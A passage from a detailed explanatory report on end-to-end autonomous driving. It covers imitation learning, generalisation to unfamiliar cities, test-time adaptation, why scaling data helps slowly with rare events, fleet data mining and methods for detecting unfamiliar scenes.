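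Later theory complicates the contrast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the network can match the expert, and that one policy covers all time steps. Human drivers don't meet the first condition, since two drivers may pass the same parked van differently, and so may one driver on two days. For such experts, Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes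 are recoverable. So the theory doesn't prove that a driving network needs DAgger, but compounding errors are still a problem in practice.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that SimLingo, a recent driving model, came much closer to collisions in simulation than the cars in its training data had, as measured by the time left before impact.

The main obstacle to DAgger is obtaining the corrections. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that manual labelling limits how far the method scales. Simulation removes the need for a human labeller, but as *OPTED* (2026) explains, closed-loop training by trial and error takes a great many steps, and the simulator has to render realistic sensor data for each one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids some of this rendering by first training a teacher in an abstract simulator without images. The teacher then supplies the corrections while a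 camera-based student drives.

### CARNOVEL, an early test on unfamiliar roads

In 2020, the best imitation methods, trained in one town in the CARLA simulator, completed nearly all routes on a standard benchmark in another. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) suspected that the towns were too similar. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, used the same training town but tested on road shapes absent from it, with ten trials per route. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

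| Method | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, from camera images | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Learning by Cheating, from exact simulator data | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep Imitative Model, from lidar | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Filos and colleagues' cautious planner | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The system in the second row read the true positions of the road and other cars directly from the simulator, so its perception was perfect, but it still failed on every roundabout. It had evidently not learned how to handle a road of that shape.

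Filos and colleagues' own method trains several networks on resampled data, scores every candidate path with each network, and picks the path whose lowest score is highest. This changes little on familiar roads, where the networks' scores are mostly similar, but on unfamiliar roads it rejects a path that any network scores as very unlike the expert's driving. The method doubled the success rate on roundabouts, but the car still failed more than half the time. Another version asked an expert for help when the scores differed too much and learned from the answers. Its success rate rose with the number of answers, although Filos and colleagues warn that such a system is prone to forgetting what it learned before.

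CARNOVEL's networks learned from a single simulated town. Today's models have far more data, but the weakness seen in the benchmarks has been slow to disappear.

### From one city to another

NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, uses recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A network proposes a four-second path for each scene and gets a score from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so the benchmark mostly tests driving on streets the network has already seen.

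To measure how much training on the same places raises scores, researchers divided the same cities into separate areas for training and testing. They then compared networks trained on the old and new divisions, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The three networks with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when their training data didn't include the area. A network without sensors, which receives only the car's own motion, scored 1.5 points lower, so the different mix of training data probably explains some of the gap. But most of the gap appeared where a drive in the old training set had passed. For DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, the gap was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Networks trained on the old division also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see.

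The loss of a few points came mostly from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. On nuScenes, separating the training and test areas raised the collision rate of another network, SparseDrive, from 0.08% to 0.79%.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Poh and colleagues' account, removing Pittsburgh from the training data had not hurt a network called DrivoR on a newer version of NAVSIM, which partly uses artificially re-rendered views. They repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other networks, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The two results can be compatible because the networks and the scenes both differed. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory also helps on re-rendered views, but their evidence from recorded scenes is hard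 to explain without memory.

Memorizing streets is fine for a taxi that drives the same ones every day, and Waymo's detailed maps serve much the same purpose. Memorization is a problem only when someone treats a score from familiar streets as evidence of how the car will drive on streets it has never visited.

Moving to another country is a harder test. *CityGen* (2026) proposes making this test routine by training on all of nuScenes' Singapore scenes and testing on all its Boston ones. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) went in the other direction, taking a policy trained on human driving in Boston and running it in simulated Singapore traffic, which keeps left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of cases. The researchers then let copies of it drive among each other on a map of Singapore, with a reward for reaching the goal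 and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or departing too far from the Boston policy's behavior. Success rose to more than 90% without any recordings of Singaporean drivers, and the driving also became more like that of local people.

This suggests that much of the difference between cities is in road layout, which a map can supply. But each test lasted only nine seconds, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so the experiment did not involve unfamiliar signs or camera images. A 90% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised driving.

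Absolute numbers from such transfers can be usefully compared only within a single study. *RoCA* (2025) reports an average path error of 0.54 metres for SparseDrive after a move from Boston to Singapore, while another team found 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Differences in training or scoring presumably explain the gap.

### Can a car adapt while it drives?

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from the team with the larger errors, describes a way for software to adjust to a new road as the car drives. The method uses two signals that need no human labels. The first is the network's uncertainty about what it detects, which the method tries to reduce. The second is the difference between where the network recently planned for the car to be now and where the car actually is. After each frame,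 the method adjusts a set of scale and offset values, which make up about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters in the network UniAD. It keeps the change only if the earlier plan would then have matched the car's actual motion more closely.

Fang and colleagues measure success by the recovery rate, the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

recovery rate = (*M*corrupted − *M*adapted) / (*M*corrupted − *M*clean)

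Heavy artificial noise in the camera images raised UniAD's collision rate on nuScenes from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation lowered it to 0.72%, which reversed about 35% of the increase.

Across six networks on nuScenes, adaptation recovered an average of 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the rise in collisions. The accuracy average falls to about 25% without one network, whose error had grown by only about 2 centimetres and which recovered 95% of that. On NAVSIM, the average recovery across seven networks was 9.3%, or about 6% without one network whose performance had barely dropped.

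In both of these tests a human had driven the recorded route, so "where the car actually is" reflected a competent driver's choices. A driverless car follows its own plan, so if it plans to drift towards the kerb and then does so, its plan and motion agree perfectly. The closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, is therefore more relevant to unsupervised driving.

Fang and colleagues tested five networks on ten routes each with noisy images, and adaptation raised the driving score of all five. TransFuser++ collided on 30% of routes with clean images, 70% with noise and 40% after adaptation. SparseDriveV2 still collided on 80% after adaptation. The results are encouraging but fragile, because a single route changes a collision rate by ten percentage points, and where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted driving score.

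They also took a version of SparseDrive trained only in Boston to Singapore, with no artificial noise. Its collision rate in Boston was 0.01%.

| Singapore district | Collision rate before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation helped everywhere, but the car remained far worse than at home.

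Adapting during a drive also has risks. A network can become more confident in a wrong reading of the scene. Bad feedback can limit or prevent recovery. UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy when the feedback had position errors of around 1 metre and heading errors of around 2 degrees, but recovered nothing at 4 metres and 10 degrees. Small errors can also accumulate from one update to the next. Without the safeguards, adaptation made SparseDrive's paths worse during one stretch of frames, and some scenes deteriorated even with the safeguards. Fang and colleagues reset the network after every nuScenes scene, so those tests did not measure drift over hours of driving.

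A car that changes its own parameters also poses a difficulty for regulators, because its driving system is no longer quite the one that passed the safety tests. After a week, a fleet of a thousand cars could be running a thousand different versions.

### How operators enter a new city

Operators mostly adapt their systems to a new city before they carry passengers there. Wang and colleagues describe expansion as gradual and city by city, with companies collecting data from human driving in the new city and continuing to train on it. They add that Wayve, a British developer, has moved large models to similar cities without new data, but needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different.

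Companies usually start in a new city with human drivers, who map the streets and gather data. In Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, Waymo began this work in 2025 with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. The software then drives under supervision. The company removes the supervisor only when it is satisfied with the results, and it often carries its own employees before the public. The supervised stage also provides the first real measurement of the share of miles that are unfamiliar. In the worked example, the software would fail about twice in 100,000 miles in the new city, compared with the 0.2 failures predicted from its home record.

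Some of the earlier evidence carries over. A lidar measures distance the same way in London as in Phoenix, and the brakes are the same. The operator has to check again whatever depends on the place:

- whether perception recognises local signs, signals, road markings and emergency vehicles
- whether prediction fits local habits, such as how small a gap drivers accept or where people cross
- whether the map and planner contain the local rules

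Left-hand traffic affects all three. Developers can mirror recordings from countries that drive on the right to get more examples, but this also reverses the text on signs, and the traffic rules are not mirror images. Britain, for example, has no general left turn on red to match the American right turn on red. Even pick-ups need new tests, because passengers have to get out on the left.

An operator has to validate its cars separately for winter, even in a city they already serve, and test their handling as well as their sensors. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, the stopping-distance formula from Vassilev and colleagues gives 107 metres at 30 mph, compared with 26 metres on dry asphalt. The car must estimate the grip and slow down before it needs to stop. Snowbanks also force pedestrians to walk in the road. An operator that has not tested these conditions can suspend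 service when it snows.

Training a driving system on new data can also make it worse at things it already did well. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* recommends including old data when training the system for a new city, but the operator still has to repeat its tests in the cities it already serves. A routine update introduced the fault that caused Waymo's school-bus failures.

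## Why does more data help so slowly with rare events?

A driving network's average performance improves fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. Ordinary driving improves first because every mile contains examples of it, while failures in unusual situations can persist through many rounds of training.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this a "march of nines". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that every nine takes the same amount of work. He had thought the technology was very close after a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. By his rough count, his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

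Each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes the same amount of work, so returns fall quickly. Going from one failure in 10,000 miles to one in 100,000 removes 90 failures per million miles. The next tenfold cut removes 9, and the one after that removes 0.9.

Karpathy was giving an impression, and work is not the same as data. In many studies of neural networks, error falls as a power of the amount of training data, *T*:

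error ∝ *T*^(−*α*)

More data helps slowly when *α* is small, because each further nine of reliability multiplies the data needed by 10^(1/*α*). That is ten times if *α* is 1, a hundred times if it is 0.5, and ten billion times if it is 0.1.

### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns from a batch of examples at a time. For each example, the training software calculates the gradient *Y*, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. It then averages over the batch:

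estimated gradient = (*Y*₁ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *n*

This estimate is right on average, but a particular batch can be well off. Its variance measures by how much.

Liu and Feng divide road events into normal and critical ones. If critical events have probability *p*, their rarity is *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that counts the gradient of every normal event as zero and still divides by *n*. They prove that, under two assumptions, both estimates have the same average, but the usual one has at least 10^*r* times the variance, which is at least a million times for one-in-a-million events.

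The proof uses the variance of a single term, which is its mean square minus the square of its mean, E[*Y*²] − *μ*². Under the two assumptions, dropping the normal events leaves the mean *μ* unchanged and reduces the mean square to *p*E[*Y*²]. The new variance is therefore *p*E[*Y*²] − *μ*², which is at most *p* times the old one.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, *r*, but *r* is a logarithm and 10^*r* is just 1/*p*. The true gradient also shrinks as critical events get rarer, since it is *p* times the average gradient in those events. To keep the noise below the signal, the number of examples has to grow as 1/*p*² when the network trains on everything, and as 1/*p* when it trains only on critical events. Dropping the normal data removes only one factor of 1/*p* because critical events remain just as rare.

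The first assumption, about the mean, is that normal events contribute nothing to the average gradient. This is roughly true of a network that already handles ordinary driving, but false of an untrained one, which learns from every mile. The second, about the mean square, is that gradients are typically as large in normal events as in critical ones. Liu and Feng expect this to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. The two assumptions suit different stages of training. Liu and Feng add that neither has to hold exactly, but a network that handles ordinary driving well might produce only tiny gradients on it, which would add little noise. The factor of 10^*r* is probably best treated as an idealised case.

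Training only on critical events would avoid the noise that normal data mostly add, but someone has to identify those events first, and what counts as critical depends on the task. A sudden cut-in matters for planning, while a half-hidden pedestrian matters for detection. A critical event can also be a sequence in which no single frame looks alarming. What counts as critical also depends on the current network, because training on situations it already handles improves it little. When the task is to train simulated traffic to provoke crashes, as in dense reinforcement learning, simple safety measures can identify the critical states. Liu and Feng write that there is not yet a theory for choosing critical events in most other tasks.

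Standard methods for unbalanced data don't solve the problem either. According to Liu and Feng, they work for ratios of up to about 1,000 common events to one rare event, while the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one. As a system becomes safer, it also produces fewer critical events that can be used to improve it.

### Why ordinary driving adds noise

Even after a network has learned ordinary driving well, recordings of ordinary driving can still produce noisy gradients, because there is often more than one right thing to do. A driver behind a slow van may overtake or wait, and a recording shows only what that driver did. Even if the network correctly gives each option a probability of 50%, a recording of a driver overtaking pushes it towards overtaking, and a recording of a driver waiting pushes it back.

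Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, both at Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, study this problem in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). They analyse a small network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example per step. In 90% of the training examples, the situation is a common one and the correct label is a coin toss. The other 10% are rare situations, each with a single right answer.

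Take a rare situation with probability *p*, and follow the weight that the network has to change to get it right.

1. In *T* steps the situation comes up about *pT* times, and each time it pushes the weight in the same direction. The signal is therefore proportional to *pT*.
2. The common examples push the weight up and down at random. These pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √*T*. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random push also falls mostly in other directions, with about 1/√*d* of it along this one. The noise is therefore about √(*T*/*d*).
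3. The ratio of signal to noise is *pT*/√(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*). The network learns the situation reliably only if this is at least about 1, which requires *T* ≥ 1/(*dp*²).

An event ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times the steps. If *d* is 10,000, a one-in-a-million situation takes about 100 million steps, in which it comes up 100 times. A one-in-ten-million situation takes 10 billion steps, in which it comes up 1,000 times. The rarer situation takes longer to come up each time, and it has to come up more times because more noise builds up between appearances.

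The exact shape of the long tail determines how fast the error falls here, although Liu and Feng consider it inessential. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common rare situation has a probability proportional to *i*^(−*b*). The closer *b* is to 1, the heavier the tail.

Suppose that after *T* steps the network has learned every situation down to rank *i* and fails on the rest. Its error *ε* is the combined probability of the rest, which is roughly *i*^(1−*b*). Solving for the rank gives *i* ≈ *ε*^(−1/(*b*−1)), so the situation at the boundary has probability

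*p* ≈ *i*^(−*b*) ≈ *ε*^(*b*/(*b*−1))

Putting this into *T* ≈ 1/(*dp*²) gives

*T* ≈ 1/(*d* × *ε*^(2*b*/(*b*−1)))

and so the error falls as *T*^(−(*b*−1)/(2*b*)). For *b* = 2 the exponent is 1/4. For *b* = 1.25 it is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1.

| Tail exponent *b* | Error falls as | Data to halve the error | Data for one more nine | One more nine without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *T*^(−0.25) | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |
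| 1.25 | *T*^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 100,000 times |

The last column covers the case where a fixed number of appearances is enough to learn any situation, so *T* grows as 1/*p*. Even then, the heavy tail makes progress slow, and noise makes it slower by squaring the factor by which *T* grows.

### Does the argument apply to real networks?

The small network can't generalise, because the right answers to its rare situations can be arbitrary and learning one doesn't help with the next. But real situations overlap, so a network that has learned to stop for a cyclist lying in the road has probably learned most of what it needs for a fallen motorcyclist. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that noise compounds from layer to layer and makes deep networks learn even more slowly, but they don't prove it, and features shared between situations make learning faster.

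The training method matters too. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained with plain gradient descent improves more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The gap was smaller with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each parameter. Developers now train most large networks with some version of Adam. The experiments tested unequal frequencies, not ambiguous labels, so they don't refute the noise argument. But a bound derived for plain gradient descent may overstate the difficulty of learning rare events.

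Nor do Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure *b* for driving. Their case for *b* = 1.25 is that it yields an exponent of 0.1, which they describe in a companion article as the range seen in practice (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026, *Driving The Long Tail*). They attribute exponents below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law", which describes how language models improve with size and data. That attribution is wrong. In the study behind the law, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published this fit:

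*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the model's average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The smaller values come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power.

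The two sets of exponents are less contradictory than they look, because Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no constant term for the part of the loss that never goes away, and a small exponent has to account for it. According to the Chinchilla formula, going from one to ten billion tokens lowers the loss of a very large model from 2.93 to 2.34. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.10. Avoidable errors matter in driving, so the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 is the fairer comparison.

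This changes the data requirement enormously. Cutting the error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 multiplies the data by 100^(1/*α*).

| Exponent *α* | One more nine | Error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's figure) | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |
| 0.28 (Chinchilla, data) | 3,700 times | 14 million times |

Collecting fourteen million times as much data is still infeasible. A developer who started with 5.6 million miles of recordings would need nearly 80 trillion miles, roughly what all the cars in the United States drive in 25 years. The conclusion that collecting more of the same data is not enough therefore still holds after the correction, though the "wall" that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe is much lower.

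None of these calculations is a forecast. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found a data exponent significantly different from the published one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts larger training runs from smaller ones, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened. The gaps in that test were around 50-fold, far smaller than the factor of 14 million used here. The formula also predicts loss on text rather than failure rates on roads.

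Researchers also disagree about why the exponents are small. Noise from ambiguous labels is one of several candidate explanations. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponents of small language models from only two properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context narrows down the next token.

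Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells a system that uses end-to-end networks only as components. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua made a related case against end-to-end training in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). They pointed out that merely checking that a system fails less than once in 1/*ε* cases takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples. A modular system can need far fewer if an accident requires several modules to fail together. For three modules that each fail once in a million cases, nearly independently, they calculate a joint failure rate of about one in 10^18.

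As with a second sensor, shared causes of failure remove most of the gain. If one failure in 1,000 disables all three modules, the joint failure rate is about one in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that cars in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than other cars, because the dangerous ones are closer and rare types of car are more often at the roadside. An overturned lorry is an exception because it is both hard to recognise and likely to be in the way.

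### What scaling has done for driving

The best public evidence on scaling in driving comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The study used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers. Waymo trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. The networks received the output of Waymo's perception system, such as positions, speeds and traffic lights, instead of raw camera images.

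The driving networks' loss fell as a power law with training compute. For the same compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trained on correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a training set must be large to include the less common manoeuvres.

They then adapted the networks to plan the car's own path along a given route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. A network failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell steadily with computing power. Better predictions therefore led to better driving, at least when only the scale changed, not the design, whereas critics of imitation learning have often found that they don't.

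The study doesn't settle the question of rare events, though. Its failures include driving too slowly, and Waymo chose the test scenarios for interest and variety, but they were still common enough to find in its logs. The results also fit a power law plus a constant better than a pure power law. The constant may be a true limit, but Baniodeh and colleagues consider the limited dataset, overlapping examples and basic inputs the leading explanations. They caution that the study covers too small a range of computing power to establish a power law for driving failures.

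Developers who favour end-to-end learning can cite the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, which is that general methods that scale eventually beat hand-designed ones. They can also use a large fleet to encounter rare events more often. The roughly 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation would cover about 105 million miles a day if each drove 12,000 miles a year, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles would happen to one of them about once a day. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's, though he used to run it and his stated concern about Waymo is cost.

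A huge fleet will record rare events, but one example a day among 105 million miles carries almost no weight in training unless somebody finds it. This is consistent with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's analysis, which rejects the idea that collecting more data will be enough by itself but doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

### Average loss and reproducible failure

Training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a rare kind of scene barely affects this average even if the network fails on it every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall, facing the traffic. Suppose ten of 100 million training scenes show this, and the network gets all ten badly wrong, with a loss of 10 in each compared with 1 in an ordinary scene. The ten scenes add one millionth to the average. Reducing the loss on ordinary scenes by 0.0001% would lower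 the average by as much, and ordinary scenes supply nearly all of the network's gradients.

The failure is reproducible, meaning that it recurs whenever the same kind of situation does, unlike a random glitch. Suppose one car meets a fallen motorcyclist once in 10 million miles and runs over every one, while another car has an unpredictable fault equally often. If the faults do equal harm, someone who cares only about the number of people hurt has no reason to prefer either car.

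There are still good reasons to treat the reproducible failure differently from the random glitch. Its rate depends on where the car drives, so it could rise tenfold in a city full of motorcycles, and every car in the fleet has the same weakness. But engineers can recreate the failure, study it and check whether they have fixed it, which is much harder with a random glitch.

### Searching the fleet's recordings

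The most direct remedy is to search recorded driving for rare situations and give them more weight in training. Tesla's version, "shadow mode", compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done and looks for disagreements. Waymo has published more detail on its own search. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how the company built a public dataset of unusual situations:

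1. Automatic rules and a multimodal language model (one that handles images as well as text) search the recordings for situations such as a uniformed person directing traffic, a cyclist losing control or a flooded road. In a case study they cut 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, or 0.1%.
2. People review what is left and keep about 30% of it, or 0.03% of the original miles.

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, this kind of selection greatly reduces the number of steps, which depends on 1/*p*², where *p* is the situation's share of the training data rather than of driving on the road. Raising that share from one in a million to one in 1,000 cuts the steps by a factor of a million. There is also some evidence of a benefit in practice. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which an end-to-end model trained on 30,000 hours of driving improved significantly with a larger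 proportion of long-tail scenarios.

A network trained on the same handful of clips thousands of times may memorize them instead of learning to recognize the situation, so it needs many variations. Overweighting rare events also distorts the frequencies the network learns, so a car trained on a great many examples of people lying in the road may start braking for tarpaulins.

The search also misses any situation nobody thought to look for. A rate of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, which is not especially rare. The situations that keep a good self-driving car from driving unsupervised may each occur once in 100 million miles, so most of them would not appear in 6.4 million miles of recordings.

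### Scenario boosting

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Mobileye proposes changing what training minimises. The proposal starts from boosting, an established method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Taken to its limit, boosting minimises the highest loss on any example instead of the average loss. This works badly for driving because the worst example is often mislabelled and the training set may contain too few variations of a rare situation.

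Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore look for the worst kind of situation and average within it:

min over *θ* of max over *s* of E[loss on examples from *G*(*s*)]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *s* is a scenario that someone could describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and *G*(*s*) supplies variations of it. A single bad label hardly affects the average loss over *G*(*s*), but a reproducible failure raises it. The formula describes a game in which the network lowers the loss and an opponent looks for the scenario where the loss is highest.

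The opponent is Meteor, an AI agent that searches millions of hours of driving. Beforehand, a vision-language model has given each clip a written description and scores for qualities such as visibility and rarity. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Meteor examines a failure of the current network and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the network underrates people whose head or legs are out of sight.
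2. It writes search queries that should turn up more cases, such as "feet hidden by car hood" or "torso visible, no legs".
3. It runs the network on the results. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the explanation, and otherwise it treats the failure as a one-off.
4. It adds the confirmed examples to the training data, and the network trains again.

When there are too few recordings of a failure, a generator called Genario makes synthetic scenes of it in other weather, light and road layouts, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026).

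The idea addresses the right problem, since it focuses training on rare cases that barely affect the average loss. But Mobileye has published no measurements of how much it helps. The loop starts from a failure already in the data, so a situation that no Mobileye car has recorded cannot trigger it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, which excludes recurring weaknesses with no simple description, such as trouble with a particular combination of speed, shadow and road curvature.

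The worst-case objective ignores frequency, so an aeroplane on the road (one of Mobileye's examples) counts as much as a fallen motorcyclist. If a scenario is nearly impossible to get right, it also stays the worst one however long the network trains on it. Developers would presumably have to cap the effort spent on each scenario or weight scenarios by likely harm, which would bring back some of the averaging.

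### Reasoning models and Waymo's long-tail test

Liu and Feng point out that a person can learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Most people would also know what to do about an aeroplane on the road without having practised. They bring knowledge from outside driving. Several developers are trying to give cars the same advantage by starting from a model already trained on text and images from the internet. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, writes out its reasoning about a scene before it plans a path.

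In the interview with Karpathy, Patel argued that a model with some common sense can understand a person waving traffic down another road without any training on that scene. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still had many gaps and it was unclear how much general ability they developed without specific training.

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset can be used to test this. It contains 4,021 clips of unusual situations, filmed with eight cameras. The model uses the data up to a critical moment to propose a path for the next five seconds. Several responses may be good, so expert raters choose three possible paths for each clip and score them from 0 to 10, instead of using the driver's path as the standard. Each path starts at 10 and loses two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency.

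A model's path earns the mark of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. For a car at 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The limits shrink to half at walking pace. Outside them, the mark falls quickly:

score = mark × 0.1^(*e* − 1)

where *e* is the deviation divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one at three seconds has *e* = 1.2 and scores 6.3, and one 2 metres to the side scores 1. The test takes the best score over the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

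Xu and colleagues report these scores for entries from 2025:

| Model | Type | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | reasoning model | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | diffusion | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | reasoning model | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | reasoning model | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | small image network | 7.54 |

Diffusion models start with random paths and refine them step by step, without written reasoning. A reasoning model scored highest, but the scores of the three reasoning models differ more from each other than the best of them does from the best diffusion model. All three build on the same language model, Qwen2.5, so the differences come from training. Poutine's final stage of training rewarded it for a high rater score, while AutoVLA's rewarded it for staying close to the recorded path. Some of Poutine's lead may therefore come from training on the measure used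 in the test. Xu and colleagues argue that the rater score is the better target, since models that stayed close to the recorded path often got poor marks from the raters.

Training on rare examples alone helped only a little. On a similar internal test, fine-tuning Waymo's simple baseline model on the dataset's 2,037 training clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Sampling several paths from the model instead of one added about as much (0.09).

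The minimum score of 4 makes it hard to judge safety from these scores. A model that drives into a pedestrian gets a 4, and so does one that harmlessly stops where no rater had proposed stopping. An average of 7.99 could come from a model that scores about 8 every time, or from one that scores about 8.4 in nine clips out of ten and 4 in the tenth. The clips are also recordings, because realistic sensor simulation would have taken too many resources, so a model's chosen path never affects what happens next.

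## Can a car tell when it does not understand the scene, and what can it do then?

A car can often detect that an object is strange, but is much worse at detecting that it has misread a scene. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising at run time that an input is unlike the training data. It takes five main forms, and each can miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. When an alarm goes off, a car with nobody on board can slow down, stop, or send a question to a remote operator.

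### Signs of an unfamiliar scene

The cheapest signal is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class *i* a score *z*(*i*) and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*))

A low top probability suggests that a classification is unreliable, but a strange object can also get a high one. The probabilities have to add up to one across the classes in the training data, and there is usually no class for "none of these", so a strange object that shares a few features with a lorry may be classified as a lorry at 98%. In many common networks, the scores that are converted into probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the input once it is far from the training data. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets 88%, and doubling the scores raises that to 98%. As a result, some of the strangest inputs can get the highest confidence.

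Developers can also train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning, as Filos and colleagues' cautious planner did on unfamiliar roundabouts. This gives no warning when the networks all make the same mistake, which may happen because they usually learn from the same drives. If nearly every person in the recordings is upright, five networks can all fail to recognize a person lying on the road. Each extra network also uses more of the car's computing power.

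Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features *h*. Engineers calculate the mean *μ* and covariance *C* of these features over the training set, and the car then computes

*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

for each new image. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. It can flag an input that gets a confident label for unusual reasons, but not a difference that the network has thrown away. Training preserves whatever helps to separate the known classes, so a sofa in the road might end up with much the same features as a parked car. And distance measures strangeness, not danger: a bright pink lorry is a long way from the training data and perfectly harmless.

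To detect unfamiliar objects by reconstruction error, developers train a separate network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary driving. The network should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers a warning. But a very good network can rebuild almost anything, including an unfamiliar object such as a sofa, while dense foliage produces large errors every day. A loose tyre 100 metres ahead covers so few pixels that its error may barely change the total.

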